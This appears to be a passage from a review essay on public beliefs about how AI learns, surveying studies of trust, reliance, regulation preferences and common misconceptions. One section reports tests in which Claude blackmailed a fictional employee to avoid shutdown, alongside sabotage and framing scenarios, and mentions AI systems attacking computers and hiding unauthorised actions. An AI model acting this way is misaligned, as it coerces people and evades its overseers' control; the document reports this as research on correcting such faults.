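Experiments can show causes more directly by giving people different texts and comparing their answers. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did this with 2,142 American adults in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Some read that AI can save energy and help monitor the environment, others read about its electricity use and the carbon emissions from training models, and a control group read neither. The researchers also varied whether the source was a scientist or a journalist, but this made little difference.

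The texts greatly changed what people believed about AI and the environment. On a scale from −100 (AI will harm the environment) to 100 (AI will help it), the control group averaged 8.5. The favourable text raised the average by about 21 points, and the critical text lowered it by 29.

The texts had much less effect on support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies. On another scale from −100 to 100, the critical text raised support by 5.4 points from a control average of 41.7, and the favourable text lowered it by 4.2 points. The paper's abstract says that favourable messages reduced support for regulation, but that effect narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.069). The effect of the critical text meets the standard (*p* = 0.027), but only because the researchers had predicted its direction in advance and could use a more lenient, one-sided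 test. A test that allowed for an effect in either direction would have given a *p*-value of about 0.054.

The favourable text had a much larger effect on support for government subsidies for heating and cooling equipment that uses AI, raising it by about 15 points. The text had praised AI for saving energy in buildings, which is the benefit the subsidy would pay for. This fits the idea that a belief affects which policy people want when the policy clearly follows from that belief.

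People also rated their knowledge of AI and the environment 4 to 5 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, after reading any of the texts. Like the people who had to explain how a zipper works, they may have realised they knew less than they had thought. A short explanation of AI could therefore teach people something and still make them feel less informed.

These texts described the effects of AI, not how it learns. The critical one mentioned training only as a source of emissions. A reader could believe everything in them and still think that training means typing in rules.

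In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of political speeches about AI. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. About 29% read no speech, and the rest read a short speech by a fictitious politician. The politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs in the optimistic version, predicted fewer jobs and lower wages in the pessimistic version, and called the future uncertain in the balanced version.

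Among people who read no speech, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic speech raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0. The optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6 points, but this result is less certain because it was not statistically significant in a simpler test.

Each speech also promised policies to match its forecast. The pessimistic politician promised to protect workers, and the optimistic one promised to promote AI. The experiment therefore can't show whether people changed their answers because they believed the forecast or because the speech suggested a policy to them.

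The speeches had a different effect when people chose from a list of nine policies. All three slightly increased support for regulating or breaking up large technology companies, for redistribution and for education, though some of these results are borderline. Even the optimistic speech did this, although it had made people less likely to want any intervention. People could tick as many policies as they liked, so reading about the subject may simply have led them to tick more.

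A few policy choices did match the speech people read. People who read the pessimistic speech were more likely to want a tax on robots than those who read the optimistic one. Support for tax credits for innovation rose by 3.3 points after the optimistic speech and 3.6 after the balanced one.

Battiston and colleagues also asked people whether they would sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org. Among those who had read no speech, 45% were willing. Willingness was 3 percentage points lower among those who read the optimistic speech and 3.5 points lower among those who read the balanced one, while the pessimistic speech made no clear difference. The balanced speech therefore made people more likely to say that politicians should act but less willing to sign a petition themselves. Only about 3% of the whole sample went on to sign.

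The effects on policy preferences did not last. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no differences between people who had read different speeches. Reading a single speech may be too weak a test of how years of news and experience change someone's beliefs. But the result is a reason not to assume that an immediate change in survey answers will change what voters demand at an election.

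### The question about chatbots

Battiston and colleagues asked respondents how systems such as ChatGPT work before any of them read a speech. Respondents could answer that the systems predict patterns, that they have developed intelligence by copying how the human brain works, or that they follow an elaborate set of rules. They could win a small bonus for a correct answer. Only 24% chose the correct answer, pattern prediction. This is close to the 28% who chose word prediction in the Searchlight survey, although that survey offered different wrong answers.

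This is therefore the only one of these studies to include both a question about mechanism and a list of policies in the same survey. If wrong beliefs lead to wrong remedies, people who think a chatbot follows rules should want different policies from people who think it copies a brain. The first belief suggests inspecting the rules. The second belief's implications for policy are less clear, but it might make people more worried about AI developing aims of its own.

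The list of policies was not designed to detect this difference. It included a minimum wage, a universal income and a tax on robots, and someone could want any of these whatever they believed about training. One option called for protecting privacy and preventing companies from collecting data on a massive scale, but it also covered face recognition and social media, so a person who chose it might not have been thinking about training data.

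The researchers found no significant difference in reactions to the speeches between people who knew little about AI and those who knew more. Unlike the 1997 American debate on global warming, this result does not support the worry that less informed people are easier to sway, though an invented speech in a survey is very different from a national debate.

### How much, which kind, and whom to blame

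People who are more worried about AI tend to want more regulation, and the experiments show that alarming texts can raise demand a little, at least for a while. This evidence concerns beliefs about AI's consequences, and it doesn't show that beliefs about how AI learns change how much regulation people want. They might do so indirectly, if finding out how a model is trained made people more or less afraid of it. Someone who hears that no programmer wrote a chatbot's replies might be alarmed that nobody can look up the line of code that caused a bad one, while someone else might be relieved to hear that a chatbot predicts text and does not think like a person.

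The evidence on the kind of regulation people prefer has the same gap. People chose subsidies for efficient heating after reading about efficient heating, and a robot tax was more popular after a warning about jobs than after a promise of new ones. These results make it plausible that a belief about training could change which rule people prefer. But none of these five studies reports whether people with different beliefs about training choose different rules, so they do not test the central link in the argument from misdirected remedies.

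We learn even less from these findings about blame. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether governments or firms should write the rules, not who is at fault when something goes wrong. A parent may want the government to regulate homework chatbots and still hold the company responsible when one gives dieting advice.

To test whether beliefs about training affect blame, researchers would have to vary what they tell people about where a chatbot's reply came from. They can also study blame by describing the same accident to everyone but presenting the AI system as an agent to some people and as an instrument to others. That would not test beliefs about training, because a person can think of a chatbot as a tool and still wrongly believe that an employee wrote its replies.

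One experiment could test all three claims. Researchers would randomly assign people to read either a short, accurate account of how a chatbot learns or an equally long text on another subject. Everyone would then read about the homework chatbot and say how strictly the government should regulate such products. They would also choose between an inspection of the company's approved answers and repeated tests of the chatbot's advice, and say who was to blame. The researchers should also ask how dangerous people think chatbots are, so that they can tell whether the account changed people's choice of rule by correcting their beliefs about training or by frightening them.

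Such an experiment would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, if about half of one group chose repeated testing. Battiston and colleagues had larger groups, with at least 2,650 people in each.

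## Whether beliefs about learning change trust and reliance

A person can say she doesn't trust chatbots and still follow one's advice on how much medicine to take. Researchers therefore distinguish stated trust, which people report in surveys, from reliance, which means acting on a system's output. Trust in the institutions behind a system is separate from both. Someone may rely on a chatbot because she assumes a regulator has tested it, or avoid it because she dislikes the company. A belief about how AI learns could change one of the three without changing the others.

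Stated trust and reliance seem to differ in surveys. Nicole Gillespie of the University of Melbourne led a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, with the accounting firm KPMG, between November 2024 and January 2025. The Rwandan newspaper The New Times reported in *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* that only 46% were willing to trust AI, but 66% relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. The two figures may not cover the same people, since only those who use AI can rely on it.

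### Use and trust in Britain

For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults online in December 2025. Between 63% and 71% trusted chatbots at least somewhat for information about elections, health, legal matters, climate change and public services, and 16% to 24% trusted them very much. For advice on personal relationships, 38% trusted them at least somewhat. Respondents generally trusted chatbots less than they trusted experts, online search, and friends and family, but more than newspapers and television.

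These figures are probably too high for the country. About 93% of the sample had used a chatbot and 68% used one at least weekly, compared with 58% and 35% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. This affects the results on trust because weekly users' odds of trusting a chatbot were 3.3 to 4.5 times other people's, depending on the topic. If only 35% of the sample had been weekly users, trust on health matters would have been roughly 55% to 58%, not 67%.

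People may trust chatbots because they have used them without trouble, or use them because they already trusted them. Their trust is less likely to come from knowing how chatbots work, since regular users in the American Searchlight survey were no better than anyone else at saying what happens when a chatbot replies.

### Trust in AI and trust in government

People who trust their government don't necessarily trust AI. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compared Denmark and Romania, which had the European Union's highest and lowest use of generative AI in 2025 (48.4% and 17.8%). In spring 2026, 67% of Danes tended to trust their national parliament, against 25% of Romanians. But in Gillespie's survey, Romanians trusted AI slightly more, averaging 4.1 on a 7-point scale against 3.8 for Danes. They also rated the safeguards around AI as more adequate, although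 EU law on AI applies in both countries.

The sample may explain part of this. More than half of the Romanian respondents had a degree, and the Romanians reported using AI more than the Danes did, whereas official figures show higher use in Denmark.

Across all surveyed countries, confidence in how organisations develop and regulate AI was the strongest predictor of trust in it, with a coefficient of 0.62, compared with only 0.11 for knowledge. People may trust AI largely because they think somebody is controlling it, although those who like AI may also be quicker to assume that the rules are adequate.

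### Machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a description of language models changes what people believe and do. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three short videos or no video. The machine video explained how the models produce text, the tool video described tasks they are good for, and the companion video presented them as possible social partners with intentions. All three videos included the same short account of how models learn from data.

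People then rated, from 1 to 7, how fully language models possess each of 40 mental capacities. The average was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. The companion video raised ratings of cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, from 4.47 to 5.00, and of emotional capacities from 1.62 to 2.15, but made no difference to ratings of bodily capacities. The machine video did not lower the ratings.

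Stated trust in the models' answers was highest after the tool video (4.77 out of 7) and lowest after the companion video (4.31), even though the companion video made models seem most human.

In August 2025, 604 new participants watched the same videos or none. They also read answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta to eight factual questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then gave their own answers. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half, some right and some wrong, contradicted themselves, for example by saying that diving is possible and then that it is completely banned. The researchers measured reliance by how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

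The videos made no clear difference to reliance overall. Agreement with Theta was 76% without a video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 77% after the companion video. Every video explained how models learn from data, so comparing these groups with the no-video group also tests whether a brief explanation of learning changes reliance. The explanation had no visible effect, but a small effect is possible because each figure has a margin of error of about five points.

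The machine video made people more wary of contradictions. Among those who saw it, agreement fell from 87% when Theta's answer was consistent to 57% when it was not, compared with a fall from 85% to 62% in the whole sample. A contradiction cut the odds of agreeing by about 65% among people who saw no video and by about 81% among those who saw the machine video.

This wariness was not useful in the experiment, because Theta's contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones. It would be useful wherever contradictions are a sign of error. People were also poor at spotting errors. They agreed with 80% of the wrong answers and 71% of the right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had deliberately chosen obscure questions, so most people had little to judge an answer by except how it was written.

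### Wording and substance

A text's wording can also suggest that AI has a mind, as when a journalist writes that nobody knows how models "think". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such wording with 815 Americans. Most read seven or eight pages that described language models or recommendation systems in either human-like or neutral terms. Before and after reading, they answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

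On 12 of the 13 measures, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the two wordings, and on the other it was inconclusive. But the 97 participants who read articles about catastrophic risks instead came to see AI's effect on society less favourably and became less confident that testing can make AI safe. The result on testing is weaker because the researchers asked different questions about it before and after the reading.

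The companion video contained claims about what language models are, whereas Hou and colleagues changed only the wording. The word "learning" in a news report may therefore matter less than the report's claims. However, Hou and colleagues did not measure reliance or the effect of hearing such language for years.

People also take cues from the product itself. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,530 American adults. Participants judged a system's answers more accurate when it spoke them as well as displaying them, but whether it called itself "I" made no consistent difference. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues varied chatbots' behaviour across more than 2,000 interactions with 115 people.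 Friendliness and competence both predicted trust.

### Teachers, gods and thieves

Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked more than 12,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …" (*From tools to thieves*, 2025). They used software to group the answers by meaning, then merged the groups into 20 dominant metaphors. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%).

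Some of the metaphors imply a theory of how AI learns. People who compared AI to a child said that it absorbs what the people around it do. Others compared it to a dog that learns tricks for rewards, which is fairly close to how engineers fine-tune models using people's preferences. The search engine and the library (5%) fit the belief that a chatbot looks up its answers.

Over the period, people increasingly compared AI to an assistant, a robot, a teacher, a friend, a child or a god. Comparisons to a computer, a search engine or someone who combines materials, such as a painter, became less common. The share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like rose by 34%. Cheng and colleagues measured this by having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" fitted each metaphor better than "it". The metaphors' warmth rose by 41% and their competence fell by 8%. The rise in warmth was small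 in absolute terms, because average warmth was close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1.

People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more and were more willing to use it. The 57 people who called it a thief trusted it less, but that is a small group. Demographic differences, the date of the survey and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding perceived warmth, competence and human-likeness raised it to 21%. The survey cannot show whether a metaphor leads to trust or whether people who trust AI choose flattering metaphors.

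### Intelligence and feelings

Believing that a chatbot is intelligent is associated with different behaviour from believing that it has feelings. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 American adults rate ChatGPT's mental states and answer 40 questions about which of two countries has the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw advice labelled as ChatGPT's, which actually came from earlier participants, and could change their answer. They switched 58% of the time when the advice conflicted with their own answer.

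People who thought ChatGPT more capable of things such as remembering, knowing and reasoning took its advice more often. Among people who attributed little or no feeling to it, those who rated its intelligence 10 points higher (out of 100) accepted about 3 more of every 100 pieces of conflicting advice. People who thought it more capable of happiness, fear and other feelings took its advice slightly less often.

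People who believed more strongly that ChatGPT is conscious tended to say they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not tend to take its advice more (−0.10). A survey that measured only stated trust would therefore have given the wrong impression of how these people behaved. The task concerned facts, and Colombatto and colleagues note that belief in a chatbot's feelings might matter more when people want relationship advice.

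The advice did not help, because it was no more accurate than the people who received it. They were right 62.7% of the time before they saw it and 63.1% afterwards. Those who happened to receive better advice were no more likely to accept it.

In this study, 43% of people said ChatGPT clearly had no conscious experiences, compared with 33% in a survey 13 months earlier. Chen and colleagues also found that ratings of models' cognitive capacities fell between November 2024 and August 2025. Yet the metaphors people used for AI had become more human-like during 2023 and 2024. This contrast may arise because the samples differed, or because people can call AI an assistant without believing that it has a mind.

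### Whether people who know more trust less

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that people who know less about AI tend to be more inclined to use it. The researchers gave people multiple-choice tests of AI knowledge and measured this inclination, which they call "receptivity". Most people expect the opposite result. When the researchers asked four groups, 64% to 74% of each predicted that people who know more about AI would be keener to use it.

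| Participants | Questions in the test | Measure of receptivity | Change for each extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 students | 25 | Willingness to use AI for written assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 401 online workers | 17 | Use of AI tools in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 |
| 1,006 Americans | 25 | Preference for AI over a person on five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 1,000 online participants | 17 | General readiness to adopt AI (1–7) | −0.04 |
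| 1,099 online workers | 25 | Preference for AI over a person on 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |

A person who got ten more answers right than another would thus score about half a point lower on willingness to use AI for assignments and a full point lower on preferring AI for the five tasks.

The paper's explanation is that AI seems more magical to people who know less about it. They see it write a poem or judge a joke, assume this takes human qualities, and feel awe. Someone who knows that a model can match patterns in jokes without a sense of humour is less impressed. People with lower scores did rate AI as more magical and were more inclined to use it, even though they thought it less capable and feared it more.

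In a final study of 1,006 people, each extra correct answer lowered the preference for AI by 0.12 points on tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, but raised it by 0.08 points on tasks that don't.

Careless answering could produce some of this pattern. A person who clicks at random does badly on the test and lands near the middle of the preference scale. If attentive people prefer a human for telling funny stories and a computer for calculations, careless people will seem to like AI more for the first task and less for the second. But carelessness probably isn't the whole explanation, because Tully and colleagues' result for students held when they excluded those who failed attention checks.

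People can also be receptive to AI without trusting it. A student may let a chatbot write an essay because she dislikes writing essays. But *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), which measured trust in AI answers to health questions, suggests that people who knew less about AI initially trusted the answers more. Warnings about AI's risks brought their trust closer to that of people who knew more, mainly by lowering it.

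In Gillespie's survey, by contrast, people with more knowledge of AI trusted it slightly more. But Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025) describes its measures of training and literacy as self-reported, so they are weak evidence of what people know. In the experiment *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who rated their AI literacy higher relied more on a chatbot but expressed less trust in its competence.

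Knowledge could also make trust more selective without changing its average level. A review, *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), describes work by Chiang and Yin in which people who had received AI literacy training relied on models that performed well and held back when the output was uncertain or flawed. This selectivity matters more for oversight than whether average trust rises or falls. But most tests of AI literacy cover far more than how models are trained. The 25-question test also covered regulation and good practice, so its results can't isolate the effect of knowing how models learn.

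### Missed faults and ignored warnings

People can only report errors they notice. In the experiment with Theta, people accepted four in five wrong answers. Outside a laboratory, some would discover the error later, perhaps when they found a shop closed, but a wrong date in a school essay might never be noticed. A regulator that judged chatbots by the number of complaints could therefore mistake a widely trusted chatbot for an accurate one. In Britain, the people who use chatbots most, and so probably encounter the most errors, are also the most likely to trust them and the least likely to worry about their risks.

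General distrust does a different kind of harm, because it leads people to ignore good evaluators along with bad ones. Suppose half of all new models are safe, and a careful evaluator approves 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones. A voter who trusts this evaluator can be 82% confident that an approved model is safe (0.45 ÷ 0.55). A careless evaluator approves every model, so she learns nothing from its approval. If she thinks the two evaluators are equally likely to have tested a model, she can be only 61% confident that an approved model is safe. If she ignores them both, her confidence stays at 50%.

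To judge which evaluator is careful, a member of the public needs to know how each one tests and who can check its work. A lesson on how models learn would not tell her this. Frightening accounts of AI could make the problem worse if they lower confidence in all testing, as they may have done among readers in the experiment by Hou and colleagues.

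## Whether misconceptions can be corrected, and which explanation is correct

An explanation of AI helps citizens only if it is accurate and they take it in. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends explanations meant to correct the public's misconceptions. The institute is an American non-profit that designs messages for advocacy groups. It wanted people to support regulation and to see that AI can repeat society's biases. It tested its wording on 8,255 people between 2022 and 2024.

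The FrameWorks Institute describes four ways Americans tend to think about AI. They see it as an innovation that makes life easier, as a rival to humans that may take their jobs and make them lazy, and as a consumer product that some people can't afford. They also consider technology objective, so when AI does harm they blame the person who misused it, not the company or the market that produced it. The institute calls this last idea "bad actors, not rigged systems", and thinks it leads people to underestimate the need for regulation.

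Lundgren and Tallberg's survey found that Americans want regulation. But someone who blames misuse may want different rules, such as heavier penalties for people who make fake videos, with no new duties for the company whose software they used.

### One sentence about patterns

The FrameWorks Institute advises advocates to begin with one sentence defining AI as a computer process "used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data". A longer version adds that AI isn't aware or conscious in the way humans are.

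The FrameWorks Institute first tried five definitions of this kind on 250 people. Each person answered nine questions about AI, read one definition, and answered the same questions again. Their answers improved, and they focused less on the idea that AI is conscious. But the institute had no comparison group that answered twice without reading a definition, so people may have improved partly because they had already thought about the questions. Only 21% said their understanding of AI had changed.

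Controlled evidence is less encouraging. In the video experiments by Chen, Kim and colleagues, a short explanation of language models as machines did not lower people's ratings of the models' mental capacities. The FrameWorks Institute also found that its definition was not enough to convince people that AI can be biased, because they still had to realise that data from a biased society contain biased patterns.

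The institute therefore wrote longer messages and tested them in three online surveys with a total of 7,867 people, who were randomly assigned to read one message or none. The table gives the results it published, as percentage changes compared with people who read no message.

| What the message explained | Belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data lead to biased results (two versions) | AI is unbiased | Down about 3% in both |
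| Biased data lead to biased results (two versions) | Biased AI causes harm | Up 3% to 7% |
| People take part at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | Down 4% and 6% |
| AI "echoes" society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | Up 2% |
| AI "echoes" the interests of powerful people | Biased generative AI causes harm | Up 6.5% |
| AI "amplifies" society's biases | AI is unbiased | Down 4% |
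| AI "amplifies" society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | Up 4% |

These effects are small. If people who read nothing averaged 50 on the 100-point scale, a 4% change would be two points. Only five of the 12 published differences meet the usual standard for statistical significance. The FrameWorks Institute tested 32 messages in these surveys, with at least five sets of questions, so if no message had any effect, about eight results would still have met that standard by chance (32 × 5 × 0.05 = 8). People also answered straight after reading, so the surveys can't show whether the effects lasted.

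The surveys also asked about support for policies such as independent audits of training data and a federal department for AI. The FrameWorks Institute published these questions but not the results, and it published no effect sizes for the definition on its own. Advocates therefore can't tell whether the messages increase support for regulation. The messages improve understanding, but assuming that this must also increase support would repeat the mistake of the deficit model.

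One of the FrameWorks Institute's recommended examples also seems to get the mechanism backwards. It describes health insurers whose software treats low past spending as a sign of high risk, and so denies extra care to Black patients, who have spent less. In the best-known case of this kind, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019, patients with *high* risk scores qualified for extra care. The software estimated need from past costs, and it gave Black patients scores that were too low because the health system had spent less on them than on equally sick white patients.

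A reader of the institute's version might seek the wrong remedy by asking the insurer to lower Black patients' risk scores, which would have worsened the bias in the real system.

### Asking people to explain a policy

Writing an explanation can affect people differently from reading one. In 2013 the psychologist Philip Fernbach and three colleagues asked Americans how well they understood policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and how strongly they supported or opposed them. Participants then explained, step by step, how a policy would work. Afterwards they rated their understanding lower, much as people do after trying to explain how a zipper works, and their positions moved towards the middle of the scale.

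People who listed reasons for their position instead of explaining how the policy worked did not become more moderate. In another experiment, people with strong views were less willing to donate a small bonus to a group on their side if they had first explained the policy.

The finding suggested an easy way to calm political arguments, but later studies did not confirm that it works. In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three preregistered replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again rated their understanding of a policy lower after trying to explain it, but their positions stayed as extreme as before and they favoured their own side just as much.

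So people can discover that they don't understand a policy and still support it just as strongly. Someone who tries to explain how a company would delete a discriminatory rule from a chatbot may notice that they don't know where the rule is. This might make them more willing to hear how training works, but these experiments did not test that. A more moderate opinion would not show that they had learned anything either, since it could still rest on the same mistake.

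### How much developers control

The FrameWorks Institute recommends telling people that humans take part in every stage of AI by choosing and cleaning the data, designing and testing the program, and interpreting the results. In its interviews and focus groups, people who had worried that AI might one day take over seemed reassured when they read that it isn't conscious. The institute counts this as progress because people then talked less about dystopias and more about what they could control.

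Good reasons support this emphasis. A company chooses to deploy a chatbot, so it shouldn't be able to blame the chatbot for what follows, as Air Canada tried to do. People who think of AI as an independent force may also see little point in making rules for it. And some harms come from decisions that officials can change now, such as using biased arrest records to decide where police patrol.

But the reassurance doesn't follow from the statement about consciousness. A computer virus isn't conscious and can still shut down a hospital. Calming people may also work against the institute's own aim, since Bullock and colleagues found that people who see AI as riskier tend to want more restrictions on it. This makes the missing results on policy support more important.

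Many AI safety researchers would say that the message leaves out the most important fact about training, that developers can't specify in advance what it will produce. They often describe language models as "grown, not built", a slogan that Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* repeats. Engineers choose the training text and the penalty for wrong predictions, but nobody writes the weights, and nobody can tell from the weights everything the model will do.

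AI models do some things their developers didn't plan. Anthropic trains its assistant Claude to be warm and conversational, but believes that models behave in human-like ways by default, without developers having to instil this. Claude once promised, for example, to deliver snacks to employees in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

### Correcting a blackmailer

The dispute is partly about facts, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is relevant to it. The paper describes how Anthropic dealt with a serious fault in its Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, Claude read a company's emails and learned that an employee called Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown.

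The researchers considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats where the model could not send emails or take other actions. In an unfamiliar situation, it seems to have fallen back on what it learned in pretraining, which included science fiction about AI systems that behave badly. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a different name.

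Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to do wrong in similar situations. Across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about ethics, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1%.

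Training on a quite different kind of conversation, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on these conversations also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on scenarios like the test lowered misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits.

People who think humans control AI can point out that engineers found the cause of a fault and nearly eliminated the fault on these tests. Those who disagree can reply that the engineers discovered the fault only by testing the model, that the obvious remedy hardly worked, and that the engineers don't fully understand why some of their better methods work. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

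Other research from 2026 is similarly mixed. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were previously trained on different documents about how they should behave. Developers can use this to steer a model, but it also means nobody can predict what fine-tuning will do from the examples alone.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods greatly reduced the faults, and also worked on models more than four times as large. They outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This is strong evidence that training can correct a fault once somebody has defined it and built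 a test for it, but weaker evidence about faults nobody has thought to test for.

It also makes the institute's account of human involvement look dated. The institute's surveys, which finished in March 2023, included two messages about people choosing data and designing programs. In this experiment, AI agents proposed the methods and the data. Claude also wrote much of the training text in the blackmail research. Misbehaviour was about 1% when Claude revised its own replies to fit Anthropic's principles, but 19% when the researchers skipped that step. People still set the goals and decided what to keep, but they did not do the work at every stage.

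Lindsey gave a less hopeful assessment from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey writes that training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also notes that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

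Not all safety researchers think today's models behave badly. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) described most current language models as "pretty well aligned", meaning that they largely behave as people would want, but he remained very worried about future ones. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one company and researchers connected with it, so it may not show how well other developers control their models.

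### Responsible for it, but unable to specify it

Both sides are partly right, because "control" can mean making the decisions about a model or determining exactly how it behaves. Developers choose what a model learns from and whether to release it, and are responsible for both decisions, but they have to test the model to find out how it behaves. Similarly, a drug company chooses every ingredient of a pill and decides whether to sell it, but needs a trial to find out its side effects. The institute's evidence about human involvement supports the claim that developers are responsible, but doesn't show that they can make a model do exactly what they intend.

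The difference affects which rules make sense. One policy in the institute's surveys was two independent audits of all the data a company uses to train its AI. Such an audit could reveal biased arrest records. But an auditor of Anthropic's 10,000 examples would have found an AI that always refused to do wrong, and the model trained on them still misbehaved 15% of the time. To catch that, a regulator needs tests of the finished model, including some the company hasn't seen, because a company can train a model to pass a familiar test.

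Safety researchers choose their examples for effect too. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people". That doesn't make the results false, but someone who knows only the blackmail story may think chatbots often blackmail people, when the researchers had designed the situation to encourage it.

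A fairer short explanation might be that people choose what an AI system learns from and whether to release it, but have to test it to find out what it will do. Researchers could test whether this explanation makes readers more or less afraid than the institute's definition does, and whether it changes their preference between data audits and tests of behaviour. If it frightened people without changing the rules they chose, advocates would have a reason to look for a better explanation.

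### Six misconceptions that are partly true

Lin sets out six misconceptions about language models and finds some truth in each.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A model is just autocomplete | Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token | Later training, and the tools and search around the model |
| Its output is the average of the internet | It learns which continuations are likely | Other prompts and settings can produce unusual ones |
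| It just memorises its training text | It can repeat some passages word for word | Most output combines patterns from many sources |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during ordinary use | The context and external memory can hold what a user wrote |
| Fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Fine-tuning changes the weights that hold the model's knowledge |
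| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | It can do many tasks without a human-like mind | Doing a task well doesn't show that it has beliefs or wishes |

The misconception that AI output is an average can survive because it often fits experience. Lin cites research in which stories written with AI help were individually more creative but more like each other. Someone who has read many of them could reasonably conclude that AI always produces the average. But AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to propose solutions and a program to score them, beat the best known answers on several of 67 mathematical problems and matched them on most of the others. Similar output is therefore common in some uses but isn't built into the models.

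Two of the six misconceptions are pairs of opposite errors, so correcting one error can push people into the other. A user who learns that chats don't change the weights may decide that the chatbot keeps nothing, and tell it something that the software then saves in a note. The FrameWorks Institute noticed a similar risk in its own advice to say that AI isn't conscious. This might strengthen the belief that AI is objective and free of human error, so the institute recommends also explaining bias.

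Lin found all of the six misconceptions except the idea of a removable filter in the AI policies of academic publishers and psychology associations. Besides the warnings about training dates and copied passages, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science state that AI can't replicate human creative and critical thinking. Lin objects that this puts a sweeping claim about minds into a rule for authors. An editor would do better to name the tasks that matter, such as checking a citation, and ask how reliably a particular system does them.

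Some of Lin's examples are less damaging than others. The American Psychological Association warns that the organisation running an AI system will probably have access to whatever people enter. Lin criticises this warning for treating all products alike, though they log and store data differently. The warning is still good advice for most people using an ordinary chatbot, but it doesn't apply to a psychologist who runs a downloaded model on her own computer, because no outside company need receive her patients' data. Lin chose these policies as illustrations, so they don't show how common such mistakes are among publishers.

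Experts' slogans can also become folk theories. "Stochastic parrots" was originally shorthand for a long critique of language models, which covered their size, the sources of their data and the harm that convincing artificial text could do. The claim that models join words without reference to meaning was only one part of it. According to Lin, such a phrase becomes a folk theory when people take it out of that context and use it as a complete account of what AI is.

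The phrase "grown, not built" can also mislead. Nobody writes the weights by hand, but a listener might conclude that a company has no control over its model and so bears no responsibility for it.

The FrameWorks Institute's one-sentence definition has the same fault that Lin finds in "just autocomplete". It describes what training does, but doesn't indicate that the finished product may search the web, send emails or run other software. The institute accepts that the definition isn't technically complete, and chose it as a starting point that advocates can add to. That is reasonable if the conversation continues, but many people will hear only the first sentence.

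### Metaphors in court

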